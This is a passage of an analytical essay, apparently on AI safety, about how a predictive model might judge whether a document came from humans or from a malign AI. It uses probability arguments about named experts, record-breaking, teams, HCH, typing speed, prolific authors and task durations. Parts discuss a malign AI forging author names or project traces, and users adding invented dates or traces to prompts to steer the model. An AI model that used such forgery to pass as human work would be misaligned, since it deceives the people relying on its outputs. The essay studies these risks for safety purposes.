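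This head count is slightly too pessimistic if capable people write more. If the 100 each posted ten papers while everybody else posted one, about 1% of the papers would be theirs. But the basic penalty still applies to a request for an unsigned proof on an ordinary website.

In the case of one paper each, suppose that each of the 100 has a 1 in 100 chance of posting the proof this year, so the expected number of human proofs on the website is one. Suppose also that malign AIs have posted ten papers, which gives prior odds of 1 to 10,000, and that all ten are proofs of this theorem. An unsigned proof is then ten times as likely to come from an AI as from a person.

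The proof may also carry the name of one of the 100 capable mathematicians. If the AIs sign their papers with names taken at random from the website, only 1 in 1,000 of their papers will carry one of those 100 names. Counting only proofs with such a name reduces the expected number of AI proofs from 10 to 0.01 and still includes the human proof. The odds are then 100 to 1 in favour of a human, so the name removes the whole penalty.

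But a malign AI that wants readers would not pick names at random. If all ten AI proofs carry the names of capable people, the odds return to 10 to 1 in favour of an AI. The name then adds no evidence, because any human author of the proof had to be one of the 100 anyway. This is why it matters so much here that, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, a label on a page is only an observation. Naming an expert helps to the extent that the name would be hard to fake, for example because the page appears somewhere that only the expert controls.

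Even a genuine name leaves the question of whether this person would have written this document. The 1 in 100 chance was an average over the capable authors. Somebody who has published partial results on the theorem for years might have a 1 in 10 chance, and somebody equally gifted who has never worked on it might have 1 in 100,000. (No single name will do much for a document that needs expertise in many distant fields at once.)

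A predictor's training data may cover a famous mathematician's current projects, usual collaborators and writing style, and any of these can conflict with the requested document. For an obscure specialist, there are fewer facts to conflict with, but also less evidence that they could do the work. The best choice is probably someone whose past work already leads towards the result.

### Records and luck

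A document that does something no human has done before doesn't prove that a machine wrote it, because people break records. No human had run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds until Usain Bolt did in 2009.

Simple probability shows how ordinary records are. If 1,000 people make comparable attempts in random order, the first attempt is automatically a record, the second has a 1 in 2 chance of beating it, the third has a 1 in 3 chance of beating both, and so on. The expected number of records is

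$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \cdots + \frac{1}{1{,}000} \approx 7.5$$

But the last person to try has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting a record. So it is quite plausible that somebody in a field will do something unprecedented, but much less plausible that a particular paper will.

The margin over the old record also matters, and how much it matters depends on the disputed shape of the tail. Under Lotka's rule, half of the people who reach the old record also double it. Under a purely exponential tail, if one person in a million reaches the old record, only one in a million of those people doubles it. In sprinting, doubling is out of the question, since Einmahl and He's 95% bound leaves room for an improvement of less than a tenth of a second. A document that slightly exceeds the best human work is therefore much easier to attribute to a person than one that far exceeds it, unless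 the tail is a power law.

Luck can let people achieve results they normally wouldn't. If 1,000 people each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening on the right idea this year, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one of them will. A user who asks for a proof by whoever found it benefits from all 1,000 chances, while a user who names one of these people in advance gets only that person's 1 in 10,000 chance. Naming someone is therefore worse than asking for whoever succeeded, though it helps when the author would otherwise be random.

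Because humans sometimes break records, the probability that a record-breaking work has a human author stays above zero, so a model can't be certain that the author isn't human. But AI systems now solve open problems too, so either a human or an AI could plausibly have written a first-ever proof, and knowing that humans break records isn't enough to determine which one did.

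## What teams and long deadlines add

A proof that draws on four distant fields is hard to attribute to any single mathematician. Suppose 1 mathematician in 100 knows each field, and knowing one field doesn't make a mathematician more likely to know another. Then only 1 in 100 million knows all four, which in practice means nobody does. But a large university could probably assemble four people who together know all four fields within a week.

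Besides pooling knowledge, the members of a group can find each other's mistakes and divide the work, which gets it done sooner without anyone being smarter. Many people can also attempt the same thing and publish only the best attempt.

Selection is the easiest of these advantages to put into numbers. If eight teams each have a 5% chance of solving a problem, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

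$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^8 \approx 0.34$$

A solution by at least one of the teams is therefore nearly seven times as probable as a solution by one particular team, even though no team has become better at mathematics. The author odds fall by the same factor.

But someone has to recognise which attempt succeeded. A referee can check eight proofs and keep the correct one, but judges choosing among eight strategies for preventing a war may well pick a bad one. If they pick at random, the chance of a good result is back to 5%.

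### Why eight attempts are worth fewer than eight

Real attempts are rarely independent. An average success rate of 5% could mean that a team has a 1 in 20 chance of solving every problem, or that it has a 50% chance on one problem in ten and no chance on the rest. In the second case, eight teams together would solve only about 10% of the problems, and eighty teams would do hardly any better.

AI systems show this pattern. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, from October 2025, reports the results of repeated attempts at FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems written by mathematicians. One attempt per problem solved 29% of them, eight attempts solved 43% and 32 attempts solved 46%. If every attempt had an independent 29% chance of solving any problem, eight attempts would have solved about 94%. Epoch then picked ten of the unsolved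 problems at random and ran each another 100 times, and none of those attempts succeeded.

A competition on the same benchmark showed that human teams' failures overlap a lot, even though teams differ from each other more than repeated runs of an AI system do.

### The human score on FrontierMath

Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes how Epoch brought around forty people to MIT in 2025, a mix of exceptional mathematics undergraduates and subject experts. They worked in eight teams of four or five and had 4.5 hours for 23 questions. They could search the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI or consult anyone outside their team. Seven were general questions that a smart undergraduate could follow. The other sixteen needed expertise in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics or number theory, and no team had experts in all four.

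The average team solved 19% of the questions, slightly less than o4-mini-medium, an OpenAI model that solved 22%. But at least one team solved 35%. Epoch also reweighted the results, because the competition's mix of difficulty differed from the full benchmark's:

| Who is answering | Competition questions | Reweighted to the full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | about 30% |
| At least one of the eight teams | 35% | 52% |
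| o4-mini-medium | 22% | about 37% |

Epoch is rightly unsure about the reweighting, since o4-mini-medium actually scored 19% on the full benchmark. So "human level" on FrontierMath could be anywhere from 19% to 52%, depending on whether we count one team or all eight and on the mix of questions.

If each of the eight teams had independently had a 19% chance of solving each question, together they would have solved about 81% of the 23 questions. They solved only 8, and on average more than half of the teams solved each of those 8.

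None of these figures is close to a human ceiling. Each team had about 12 minutes per question, whereas a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. That page also reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems, so the competition may have marked some answers against a faulty key. AI scores have since far exceeded the human ones. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports 87% for Claude Fable 5 on the tiers the competition drew on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the company's own figure of 98% for GPT-6 Astra on the harder fourth tier.

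A predictor also has to decide, largely from the name on the document, whether the output comes from a single team or a larger group. Teams in the competition generally scored between 13% and 26%, so a score of 35% in one afternoon would be surprising from a single team, but the participants did achieve it collectively.

### Bigger teams and more influential papers

Outside competitions, people increasingly do research in teams. The average paper in science and engineering had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Even in mathematics, which has a reputation for solitary work, the share of papers with more than one author rose from 19% to 57%. The arts and humanities are the exception, where more than 90% of papers still have a single author.

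Team papers also receive more citations. In science and engineering, they averaged 1.7 times as many as solo papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many by 2000. In the 1950s the most heavily cited papers were more likely to come from solo authors, but by 2000 a team paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to reach 1,000 citations. Self-citation explains only a little of this advantage.

Team papers' higher citation counts don't establish that adding a colleague doubles the quality of the work, because citations measure influence, and successful researchers may find it easier to attract collaborators and money. Jones, Wuchty and Uzzi (2008), in *Multi-university research teams*, examined 4.2 million papers and found that collaborations between universities had the highest impact when they included a top-tier university, so some of the advantage probably comes from who is on the team. Teams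 are also not obviously more efficient, since a typical team paper has 3.5 authors or more but only 2.1 times the citations of a solo paper, which is fewer citations per author.

Efficiency matters less for inferring who wrote a text, because the predictor's only evidence is the finished text. Several listed authors make an outstanding laboratory paper more believable, but they would look odd on an outstanding poem.

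### What more people cannot speed up

Fred Brooks, who had managed an operating system project at IBM, observed in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The existing staff have to train the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. A group of $n$ people contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs who may need to talk, which is 10 pairs for 5 people and 1,225 for 50.

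Suppose, as a toy example, that each person loses 1% of their working time to talking with each colleague. A group of $n$ then does the work of $n \times (1 - 0.01(n-1))$ people working alone. Fifty people do the work of about 25, and 101 people get nothing done because they spend all their time talking. Real organisations avoid this by splitting into small groups that rarely need to consult each other, but that only works if the task splits in the same way.

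Some steps also have to wait for others. Take a project that would occupy one person for ten years, two of which consist of steps that must follow one another. If the rest divides perfectly among $n$ people, the project takes

$$2 + \frac{8}{n} \text{ years}$$

Suppose a project needs two years of work that must be done in sequence and eight person-years that can be divided among a team. Eight people would finish in three years and eighty in 2.1, but no team could finish in less than two. Extending the deadline in a request can therefore make an output humanly achievable when adding people cannot. Hubinger and colleagues similarly point out that, for a predictive model, a year of research is less likely to appear overnight than over a year. The separate short runs they prefer therefore limit how much consecutive work a user can get.

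### Testing the five-year standard

Two of the longest efforts in mathematics show that the max human standard (highly capable people, perfect conditions and about five years) is hard to apply.

The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. About a hundred authors contributed to the proof, which runs to more than 10,000 pages in several hundred articles, mostly published between 1955 and 2004. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein laid out a 16-step programme for finishing it, and in 1983 he announced that it was complete. One case still had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed in 2004 with about 1,200 more pages.

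A hundred people working for fifty years would be 5,000 person-years, but the true total must be much lower because few of them worked on it for that long. A thousand people could supply that many person-years in five years. But there may not have been a thousand people able to do the work, and the later parts relied on methods from earlier ones, particularly a 1963 theorem by Walter Feit and John Thompson. I don't think anyone can confidently say whether a perfectly organised group starting in 1955 would have finished by 1960.

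Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem mostly alone and in secret from 1986, and announced a proof in June 1993. Reviewers then found a gap, which Wiles and his former student Richard Taylor repaired in September 1994. The proof took about eight years, mostly of one person's work. A group might have been faster, if only because someone would have spotted the gap sooner. But if Wiles spent most of that time getting used to difficult ideas, more people would have helped little.

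So whether either proof falls within max human depends on choices that the definition leaves open. "Highly capable people" could mean ten experts or every expert alive. "Perfect conditions" could mean secure funding and a quiet office, or no coordination losses, which no real group has achieved. The group could start with the knowledge of 1955 or of today. Selection also matters, since eight groups with five years each can accomplish more than one group can.

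Which tools to allow the group is probably the most awkward of these choices. Hubinger and colleagues restrict the method to predicting "(augmented) humans" but don't settle what the augmentation includes. Allowing computers and a good library seems unobjectionable. But if the group can use a 2026 AI system for the difficult parts, the output may count as human-achievable even though an AI wrote most of it, and the limit no longer excludes AI authors.

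The definition sets a rough ceiling, which is good enough to exclude requests for a thousand years of progress. It is much less useful for locating the human boundary, because as conditions get closer to perfect, the group looks less like any group the predictor has evidence about.

### Groups that never existed

Some proposals idealise the group much further. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (posting as paulfchristiano, 2018) imagines a man called Hugh with a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine himself, so Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH".

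If Hugh just passes every question on, nothing gets done. But suppose someone asks him to prove a conjecture that he can't prove himself. He sees that it would follow from three smaller results, so he asks the machine to prove each of them. The copy that receives one of these breaks it up again, and so on until the pieces are small enough to prove in one sitting. The copies pass their answers back up to the first Hugh, who puts them together.

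In the comments, a reader asked what HCH could do with ten levels, one day of thinking per person and ten questions each to the level below. Christiano guessed that it might get from no calculus to general relativity, while conceding that most people were less optimistic. The reader pointed out that one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus. Such a tree contains

$$1 + 10 + 10^2 + \cdots + 10^9 \approx 1.1 \text{ billion}$$

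copies of Hugh, who together put in about three million person-years. If each copy can ask all its questions at once, the longest chain takes only ten days of thinking.

On size and time alone, HCH would easily pass the five-year test, with fewer people than live in India. The main question is whether hard thinking can be divided into one-day pieces. Wiles's proof looks difficult to divide this way, since he spent years building an understanding that would be hard to hand over in notes. A defender of HCH could reply that Wiles also worked one day at a time, relying on his memory of earlier results, and that written notes might work almost as well as memory.

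For a predictor, the more immediate problem is that nobody has been able to copy Hugh. Christiano calls HCH an inaccessible ideal and describes versions that one could build, in which an algorithm predicts what a human would say if the human could consult the algorithm's own predictions. An AI system produces the answer at every level of these versions. A well-informed predictor should therefore conclude that a document presented as the output of HCH is a thought experiment, a hoax or the work of an AI.

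HCH may still be a reasonable way to think about what a person would conclude with unlimited help. It could also guide how a user splits a problem into separate requests, each for an answer that an ordinary human could write. But the answers to the small questions have to go back into the larger ones, and Hubinger and colleagues are wary of training a model on its own outputs in this way. This makes the model more likely to predict AIs, including itself, and if any version along the way starts predicting a malign AI, the error can spread through the whole procedure. They think the method could conceivably overcome these difficulties.

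A user might describe a less exotic group, such as a team whose strengths and weaknesses match the model's, so that the work can be divided into pieces the model handles well. Hubinger and colleagues note that even this may make the model suspect that the "humans" are an AI.

### The traces a real team leaves

A simple way to make an ambitious request seem achievable by humans is to add a sentence such as "fifty researchers worked on this for five years". If true, this would help a great deal. But fifty researchers would also apply for grants, give talks, circulate drafts, hire students and discuss their work online, and some of this would probably appear in the training data of a predictor trained on the internet.

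Suppose each person on a project has a 5% chance per year of leaving a public trace of it. For one person working alone for seven years, as Wiles did in secret, the probability of no trace is $0.95^7$, or about 70%. For twenty people over five years, it is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. If the predictor would otherwise have given a 1 in 100 chance that a team of twenty had spent the past five years on the problem, the lack of traces lowers this to about 6 in 100,000. The classification of finite simple groups took several hundred articles, which the people working on it could not have hidden.

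The calculation treats leaks as independent, which is wrong for an organisation with strict rules about secrecy. Companies and governments have hidden large projects, including the Manhattan Project, which employed more than 100,000 people. Even so, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed in 1942 that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb, because their physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. A secret project is also an odd explanation for a paper that appears on a public website, unless the secrecy has just ended.

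The absence of traces is evidence against a team's existence only if the predictor's training data cover the period when the team would have been working. A user could avoid this problem by dating the document five years after the training data end, which leaves time for an imaginary team to form and finish. However, somebody could also build a dangerous AI in those five years.

Alternatively, the user can put the traces in the prompt, such as a grant announcement, abstracts of talks and an early draft with a mistake in it. Extra detail usually makes a scenario less probable, but these details lower the probability only slightly because a real team would very likely have produced something like them. If a real team would almost certainly leave such traces and a malign AI would forge them only 1 time in 10, including them cuts the odds of a malign author by a factor of ten. Including them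 doesn't help against an AI that always forges them.

Traces of a project that the predictor saw in its training data are stronger evidence of human work than any that a user invents, particularly if they date from before an AI could have forged them. For example, a research group with a grant from 2015 and a decade of partial results is a believable source for the next result in the series.

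## Speed and volume of output

Suppose someone posts a question on a web forum and a 5,000-word answer appears four minutes later. The answer may be one that thousands of people could write in an afternoon, but nobody can type the 1,250 words a minute needed to write it in four minutes.

The timing is evidence about the author in addition to the text. Let $T$ be the text and $t$ the time it took to appear. The likelihood ratio from the author odds then splits in two:

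$$\frac{P(T, t \mid A)}{P(T, t \mid H)} = \frac{P(T \mid A)}{P(T \mid H)} \times \frac{P(t \mid T, A)}{P(t \mid T, H)}$$

For an ordinary text, the first factor may be close to 1. The second compares how often an AI and a person would deliver that text so quickly, and it can be very large even when the first is not. The same formula covers volume if $T$ is everything an author produced and $t$ is the period they produced it in.

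### How fast people type

*Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018) analysed the typing of 168,960 volunteers, who each copied 15 short sentences. They averaged 52 words a minute, counting five characters as a word, with a standard deviation of 20. The fastest tenth typed more than about 78 words a minute, and the very fastest reached 120 or more. The gaps between keystrokes had a lower limit of about 60 milliseconds, so a typist who sustained that pace would produce about 200 words a minute.

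Typing is slower on phones, where the fastest of more than 37,000 volunteers in FCAI's *Smartphone typing speeds catching up with keyboards* (2019) reached 85 words a minute. The table also includes ordinary speech, at roughly 150 words a minute.

| Method | Words a minute | Words in four minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Average typist | 52 | 206 |
| Fastest typist on a phone | 85 | 340 |
| Fastest typists on a keyboard | 120 or more | 480 or more |
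| Ordinary speech | about 150 | about 600 |
| One keystroke every 60 milliseconds | 200 | 800 |
| The forum answer | 1,250 | 5,000 |

At 1,250 words a minute, the keystrokes would be 9.6 milliseconds apart. A standard USB keyboard reports to the computer only every 10 milliseconds.

The typing speeds also overstate how fast people can write, because the volunteers were copying text. Dhakal and colleagues chose copying because it separates finger movement from deciding what to write. Most volunteers had taken a typing course, and they had come to a commercial website to test their speed, so the average person is probably slower. These differences matter little for the forum answer, which is six times too fast even for the 200-word limit. They would matter for a 400-word answer produced in four minutes, because few people could compose that quickly, even though a fast typist could copy the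 same text in that time.

### Innocent explanations for a fast answer

The forum answer could still have a human author if the words existed before the question did. Suppose the odds that an AI wrote a 5,000-word answer on this forum are normally 1 to 100, and half of the AI answers arrive within four minutes. If 1 in 500 human answers of this length is a prepared text that somebody pastes in straight away, the odds become

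$$\frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1/2}{1/500} = 2.5$$

On a forum where regular members keep long guides ready for common questions, the figure might be 1 in 20. The odds that an AI wrote the answer would then be only 1 to 10, even though it arrived just as fast.

A fast answer may have been written beforehand, but this is less likely if it closely fits the question. Someone could easily have a guide to visa applications ready, but not a discussion of three error messages that the questioner has just quoted, unless the same person wrote both, since some sites let people post a question together with its answer. A close fit also makes it less likely that the author reused someone else's text. Reused text has an original that can be found, so if the predictor was trained on a lot of the relevant writing and the answer matches none of it, copying from a public source becomes less likely still, although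 the author may have a private template.

Dictation doesn't make the forum answer plausible for a human, because ordinary speech would produce only about 600 words in four minutes. It would make a 500-word answer plausible, which would require 125 words a minute. Almost no one types that fast, but it is a fairly relaxed speaking pace.

Co-authors could in principle type a 5,000-word answer in four minutes, since 24 average typists together manage about 1,250 words a minute. But they would also have to divide up the answer and decide what to write in that time. Given an afternoon, five people could comfortably write 1,000 words each.

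A ghostwriter can't type faster than the person whose name is on the text, so ghostwriting explains volume much better than speed. If ten ghostwriters each write two novels a year for one famous author, that author appears to write twenty a year.

If none of these explanations fits, the forum answer most likely came from someone who pasted the question into a chatbot. The author is then an AI, but hardly a malign one. Ordinary chatbots are fast too, so speed alone is weak evidence for the kind of author that makes a prediction dangerous.

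### Scientists who publish every few days

Academic publishing has the best records of extreme human output. *The scientists who publish a paper every five days* (Ioannidis, Klavans and Boyack, 2018) reports that more than 9,000 authors in Scopus, a database of academic publications, each published more than 72 full papers in at least one year between 2000 and 2016.

About 86% of these authors worked in physics, where a collaboration can have over a thousand members and list them all on every paper. Another 909 records had Chinese or Korean names, and Scopus sometimes merged several people with the same name into what looked like one very prolific author. After removing these groups and various errors, Ioannidis and his co-authors had 265 people left.

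The record holder, materials scientist Akihisa Inoue, passed the threshold in 12 different years and had his name on 2,566 papers. But across the group, these authors were first author on only 7.1% of their papers and sole author on 1.4%. For someone with 72 papers a year, that comes to about five as first author and one as sole author, which is a lot but not extraordinary.

The authors mentioned hard work, large teams, many young researchers to mentor and only a few hours of sleep a night. Some of the volume also reflects loose standards for authorship. A widely used set of medical guidelines requires every author to contribute to the research, help write or revise the paper, approve the final version and take responsibility for it. Of the 27 authors who completed a survey, 19 admitted they failed to meet at least one of these requirements more than a quarter of the time. The group is small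 and self-selected, and Ioannidis and colleagues suspect the true proportion is higher. They also stress they have no evidence of wrongdoing by the 265 authors.

Very short papers are another explanation for high output. Three crystallographers each published more than 600 articles, usually with few co-authors, in one journal that specialised in brief reports of crystal structures, which take far less work than a typical paper.

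A sudden increase in someone's output is also less suspicious than it looks. In their best year, some cardiologists published 10 to 80 times their annual average from ages 35 to 42. Output often rose when a researcher took charge of a department and dropped sharply when a successor took over.

The number of extremely prolific authors has kept growing. *Evolving patterns of extreme publishing behavior across science* (2024) used a lower threshold of more than 60 papers a year and found 1,226 such authors outside physics in 2022. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so chatbots can explain very little of the growth up to then. *Do we really need to worry about hyper-prolific authors?* (Grove, 2026) describes a later count by researchers at the American University of Beirut, who found 9,011 authors outside physics with at least 72 papers in some year between 2019 and 2024.

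Given these records, a predictor should treat a long list of papers under one name as much more compatible with human work, but they are little evidence of how many papers one person can write. A request for the 80th paper of the year from the head of a large laboratory is therefore quite plausible in volume, while 80 sole-authored papers in a year would be far outside anything the 265 did.

AI is now changing the normal rate as well. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. The researchers used a program to detect abstracts that a language model had probably helped write, and counted authors as adopters from their first such paper. After adoption, these authors posted 36% to 60% more papers than similar non-adopters, depending on the preprint website.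 The data end in June 2024, before the much better models of the past two years.

This doesn't establish that AI caused the whole increase. Researchers might start using a language model because they have several papers to finish, and the detector can miss heavily edited text. But even a moderate increase in everyone's rate can greatly increase the share of authors with extreme output. Suppose the number of papers per author has an exponential tail and 1 author in 1,000 reaches some threshold. If everyone becomes 36% faster, about 1 in 160 will reach it.

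### Novelists and limits on uploads

Novelists usually can't divide their work among a laboratory's staff, so their output is a better measure of what one person can write. The British romance novelist Barbara Cartland wrote 23 novels in 1976, dictating them to a secretary. If each had 50,000 words, she produced about 3,150 words a day. An average typist could copy that much in an hour, and a speaker could read it aloud in about 20 minutes. So a novelist's maximum output depends mostly on how quickly they can think of sentences and how many days in a row they can keep doing it.

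Publishers Weekly's *KDP Will Limit Daily Number of New Titles* reports that in September 2023 Amazon limited users of Kindle Direct Publishing, its service for self-published books, to creating three new titles a day. That allows 1,095 a year, nearly 48 times Cartland's output. Gizmodo's *Amazon Restricts Authors to Self-Publishing Three Books a Day* sarcastically called the new limit "a Totally Human Amount" and reported that the previous one, which Amazon would not disclose, was higher.

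Amazon's publishing limit makes more sense as a limit on abuse than as an estimate of how fast people write. Amazon said it had not seen a spike in publishing and expected the rule to affect very few publishers, and users could ask for an exception. Amazon told ALLi, an association of self-published authors, that the limit also covers books with hardly any text, such as blank journals, which a person can easily produce at that rate. A novelist moving thirty old books to Amazon may also want to upload them all in a week, although writing them took decades. Publication dates show only when a work became available, so they can make a human author look impossibly fast.

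Academic organisations have mostly responded with scrutiny and fees. In November 2025 the company Clarivate excluded 432 people from its yearly list of highly cited researchers because of concerns that included extreme publication rates. Grove also quotes Giovanni Abramo, who studies research productivity and thinks publishers should ask very prolific authors to explain what they contributed. *Prolific authors and why they're a problem*, a researcher's blog post, mentions that some conferences, including the AI conference IJCAI in 2026, have begun asking authors to pay. A fee discourages mass submission without anyone having to decide how many papers a human can write.

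Suspicion based on a count can easily be wrong. Predatory Publishing's *Hyper prolific authors in Jan Feb 2025* (2025) listed 52 authors who each had more than 60 articles in the first 59 days of that year, or more than one a day. The blog acknowledged that there might be reasonable explanations, and had already found one for some of the authors with 78 articles.

### How long hard tasks take

Typing speed is almost no guide to how long a person needs to write a difficult program. A ten-line fix may take two days to find and a minute to type, so a model's time should be compared with the time people need for the whole task.

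METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has recorded how long people take to complete many tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed rating AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured as the time a human expert needs. METR therefore pays people to attempt its tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are skilled professionals who average about five years of relevant experience, and METR asks them to work as quickly as possible.

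METR takes the geometric mean of the completion times from successful attempts and excludes failed ones. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the geometric mean is $\sqrt{2 \times 8} = 4$ hours, which is lower than the ordinary average of five. But METR thinks its times probably overestimate what an expert would need, because someone who already knows a project doesn't have to spend hours getting familiar with it.

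To judge a suspiciously fast output, we also need to know how much people's speed varies. Suppose a task typically takes eight hours and somebody finishes it in one. If completion times follow a lognormal distribution and one standard deviation is a factor of two, then one hour is three standard deviations below the typical time, and only 1 person in 740 is that fast. If one standard deviation is a factor of three, about 1 in 34 is that fast. A few measurements of the typical time aren't enough to distinguish between these cases.

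There are hardly any measurements of how long people take to finish long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) describes a set of 228 tasks, including 31 that it estimates take people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. In the previous version it had measured 6 out of 14, so the new set has more long tasks but fewer measured ones. METR also warns that its ratings of AI systems are unreliable above 16 hours. The set provides no measure of how long people would need for a job like porting Bun, a large program for running JavaScript. That port took 11 days with AI help.

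METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as one long task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix can reveal a new problem. Such work is hard to divide among people, so a large team is a poor explanation for a fast result.

### What a predictor can see of time

A predictor can use the speed of an answer only if the text indicates it. A plain transcript looks the same whether the answer took four minutes or four months. The forum example is suspicious only because the page shows two timestamps. Without them, the predictor has to rely on some typical delay, and a 5,000-word answer is unremarkable.

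Other cues are less obvious. A reply must come after the message it answers, and an article analysing this morning's court ruling must have been written since the ruling. A paper may list the dates when the journal received and accepted it. A version history contains many cues, because each pair of saved versions shows how much text was added and in how much time. If 3,000 words appear between two versions saved a minute apart, somebody pasted them in, possibly just moving them from another file.

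Models don't necessarily interpret these cues well. Hubinger and colleagues asked a GPT-3.5 model whether newspaper excerpts were authentic, and varied the dates. The model often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date, but it could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100. It also accepted a report of snow in New York in July and one about midterm elections in a year that had none. These were informal tests of an old model, and current models may do much better.

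Developers could make dates more informative by attaching the true date and web address to every training document. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers also commit to never including a false date in the training data, so that dates are reliable evidence of when a document was written. Ideally, the model would then treat a false date in a user's prompt as real.

Trustworthy dates also make fast output more suspicious. Hubinger and colleagues' remark about a year of research appearing overnight applies when a user feeds the output of one simulated year into a new prompt, because the finished work is there from the start and the predictor has to infer where it came from.

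A later date helps only until the added risk of a malign AI outweighs the extra time for people. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the hidden-AI baseline is 1 in 10,000, the chance of a malign AI rises by 1 in 1,000 each year, and such an AI would certainly produce the research.

| Time until the research appears | Chance that people produce it | Chance of a malign AI | Approximate odds of a malign AI against people |
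|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1 to 1 |
| 1 year | 1% | 0.11% | 1 to 9 |
| 5 years | 20% | 0.51% | 1 to 39 |
| 20 years | 60% | 2.01% | 1 to 30 |

The five-year date is the safest of the four. At later dates, the risk of a malign AI grows faster than the chance that people finish. If the baseline is much higher, at 1 in 100, the twenty-year date becomes the safest, because a hidden AI is equally likely to exist whatever the date, while people are more likely to finish if they have more time.

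Putting a future date on a prompt gives the researchers in it more time only if the model predicts text from that year. Hubinger and colleagues' best guess in 2023 was that models mostly predicted a present-day document with a future date on it. In that case, writing "2031" at the top of the page does not add five years of research, and the model may well continue the page as fiction.

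## Outputs whose parts are humanly possible but whose whole is not plausible

Suppose a programming handbook has 100 short chapters, each of which thousands of people could write well. It can still be unlikely that one person wrote the whole handbook, even over several years, because that person would have had to write all 100 chapters well.

### One hundred good chapters

If an ordinary author does each chapter well 90% of the time, and doing one well has no bearing on the next, the probability that all 100 are good is

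$$0.9^{100} \approx 0.000027$$

or about 0.003%. An AI system that always does them well would be nearly 38,000 times as likely as this author to produce the handbook.

But authors differ. Suppose that 1% of them do each chapter well 99.9% of the time. An author like that completes the whole handbook well about 90% of the time, so for an author picked at random the probability is

$$0.99 \times 0.9^{100} + 0.01 \times 0.999^{100} \approx 0.009$$

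or about 0.9%, and nearly all of it comes from the strong authors. The AI's advantage drops from 38,000 to about 110. Multiplying the average success rate, which is 90.1%, would still have given 0.003%. The mistake is to treat the chapters as independent when they share an author, and here it overstates the case for an AI by a factor of about 300.

A predictor that reads the handbook in order can correct for this as it goes. A good chapter is 1.11 times as likely from a strong author as from an ordinary one. The odds start at 99 to 1 against the author being strong, become even after 44 good chapters, and end at about 340 to 1 in favour. Meanwhile, the chance that the next chapter will be good rises from 90% to almost 99.9%, so later good chapters are hardly surprising.

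This only works if there are enough strong authors. If they were one in a million, they would account for fewer good handbooks than ordinary authors who got lucky, and the 0.003% estimate would be about right. Even strong authors are unlikely to write only good chapters if the work is long enough. A strong author has a 37% chance of writing 1,000 good chapters in a row but only a 0.005% chance of writing 10,000.

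Keeping a handbook consistent gets harder faster than the handbook gets longer, because every chapter has to agree with every other. With 100 chapters, the handbook has 4,950 pairs of chapters. If each pair has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a clash, such as two names for the same function, the chance of no clashes is 0.7%. With 200 chapters there are 19,900 pairs, and the chance falls to about 2 in a billion. Real authors do far better because a single list of function names prevents hundreds of clashes.

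### How a chess score adds up moves

Chess officials have dealt with this problem for years. A chess engine, a program that analyses positions, plays better than any human, but a person could have found almost any single move it recommends. The evidence that a player is secretly consulting one is therefore usually spread over many moves.

Kenneth Regan, a professor at the University at Buffalo, built the best-known detection system. It predicts how often an honest player of a given rating will choose the engine's favourite move. For a player rated 2100, the rate is about 50% (Regan, 2025, *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained*). It ranges from 39% for a player rated 1400 to 61% for one rated 2800, who is among the best in the world. The range is this narrow partly because some positions have an obvious best move that everybody finds.

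The full version of the system estimates a probability for every legal move in every position. The slides for *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* give this formula:

$$p_i = p_1^{\,\exp\left((\delta_i/s)^c\right)}$$

Here $p_1$ is the probability of the best move, and $\delta_i$ is how much worse move $i$ is than the best move. Better players have a lower $s$, which measures sensitivity to small differences, and a higher $c$, which measures how consistently they avoid large mistakes. The probabilities of all legal moves must sum to 1, which determines $p_1$.

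For example, in a position with only two legal moves, where the worse one has $\delta = s$, the exponent is $e$, about 2.72. Solving $p_1 + p_1^{2.72} = 1$ gives 67% for the better move and 33% for the other. For a player with half the $s$ and a $c$ of 0.3, the better move's probability rises to 70%, so one such choice gives almost no information about who is playing.

Even a whole tournament can give fairly little evidence of how well someone played. Anatoly Karpov and Mikhail Tal tied for first place in Montreal in 1979 with 12 points each from 18 games. The slides estimate from their moves that Karpov played at a level of 2625 ± 155 and Tal at 2730 ± 185. These ranges overlap so much that the moves don't show who played better.

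To turn many moves into one score, let $p_j$ be the probability that an honest player matches the engine on move $j$, and let $M$ be the number of matches that actually occurred. If the moves are independent, the score is

$$z = \frac{M - \sum_j p_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}}$$

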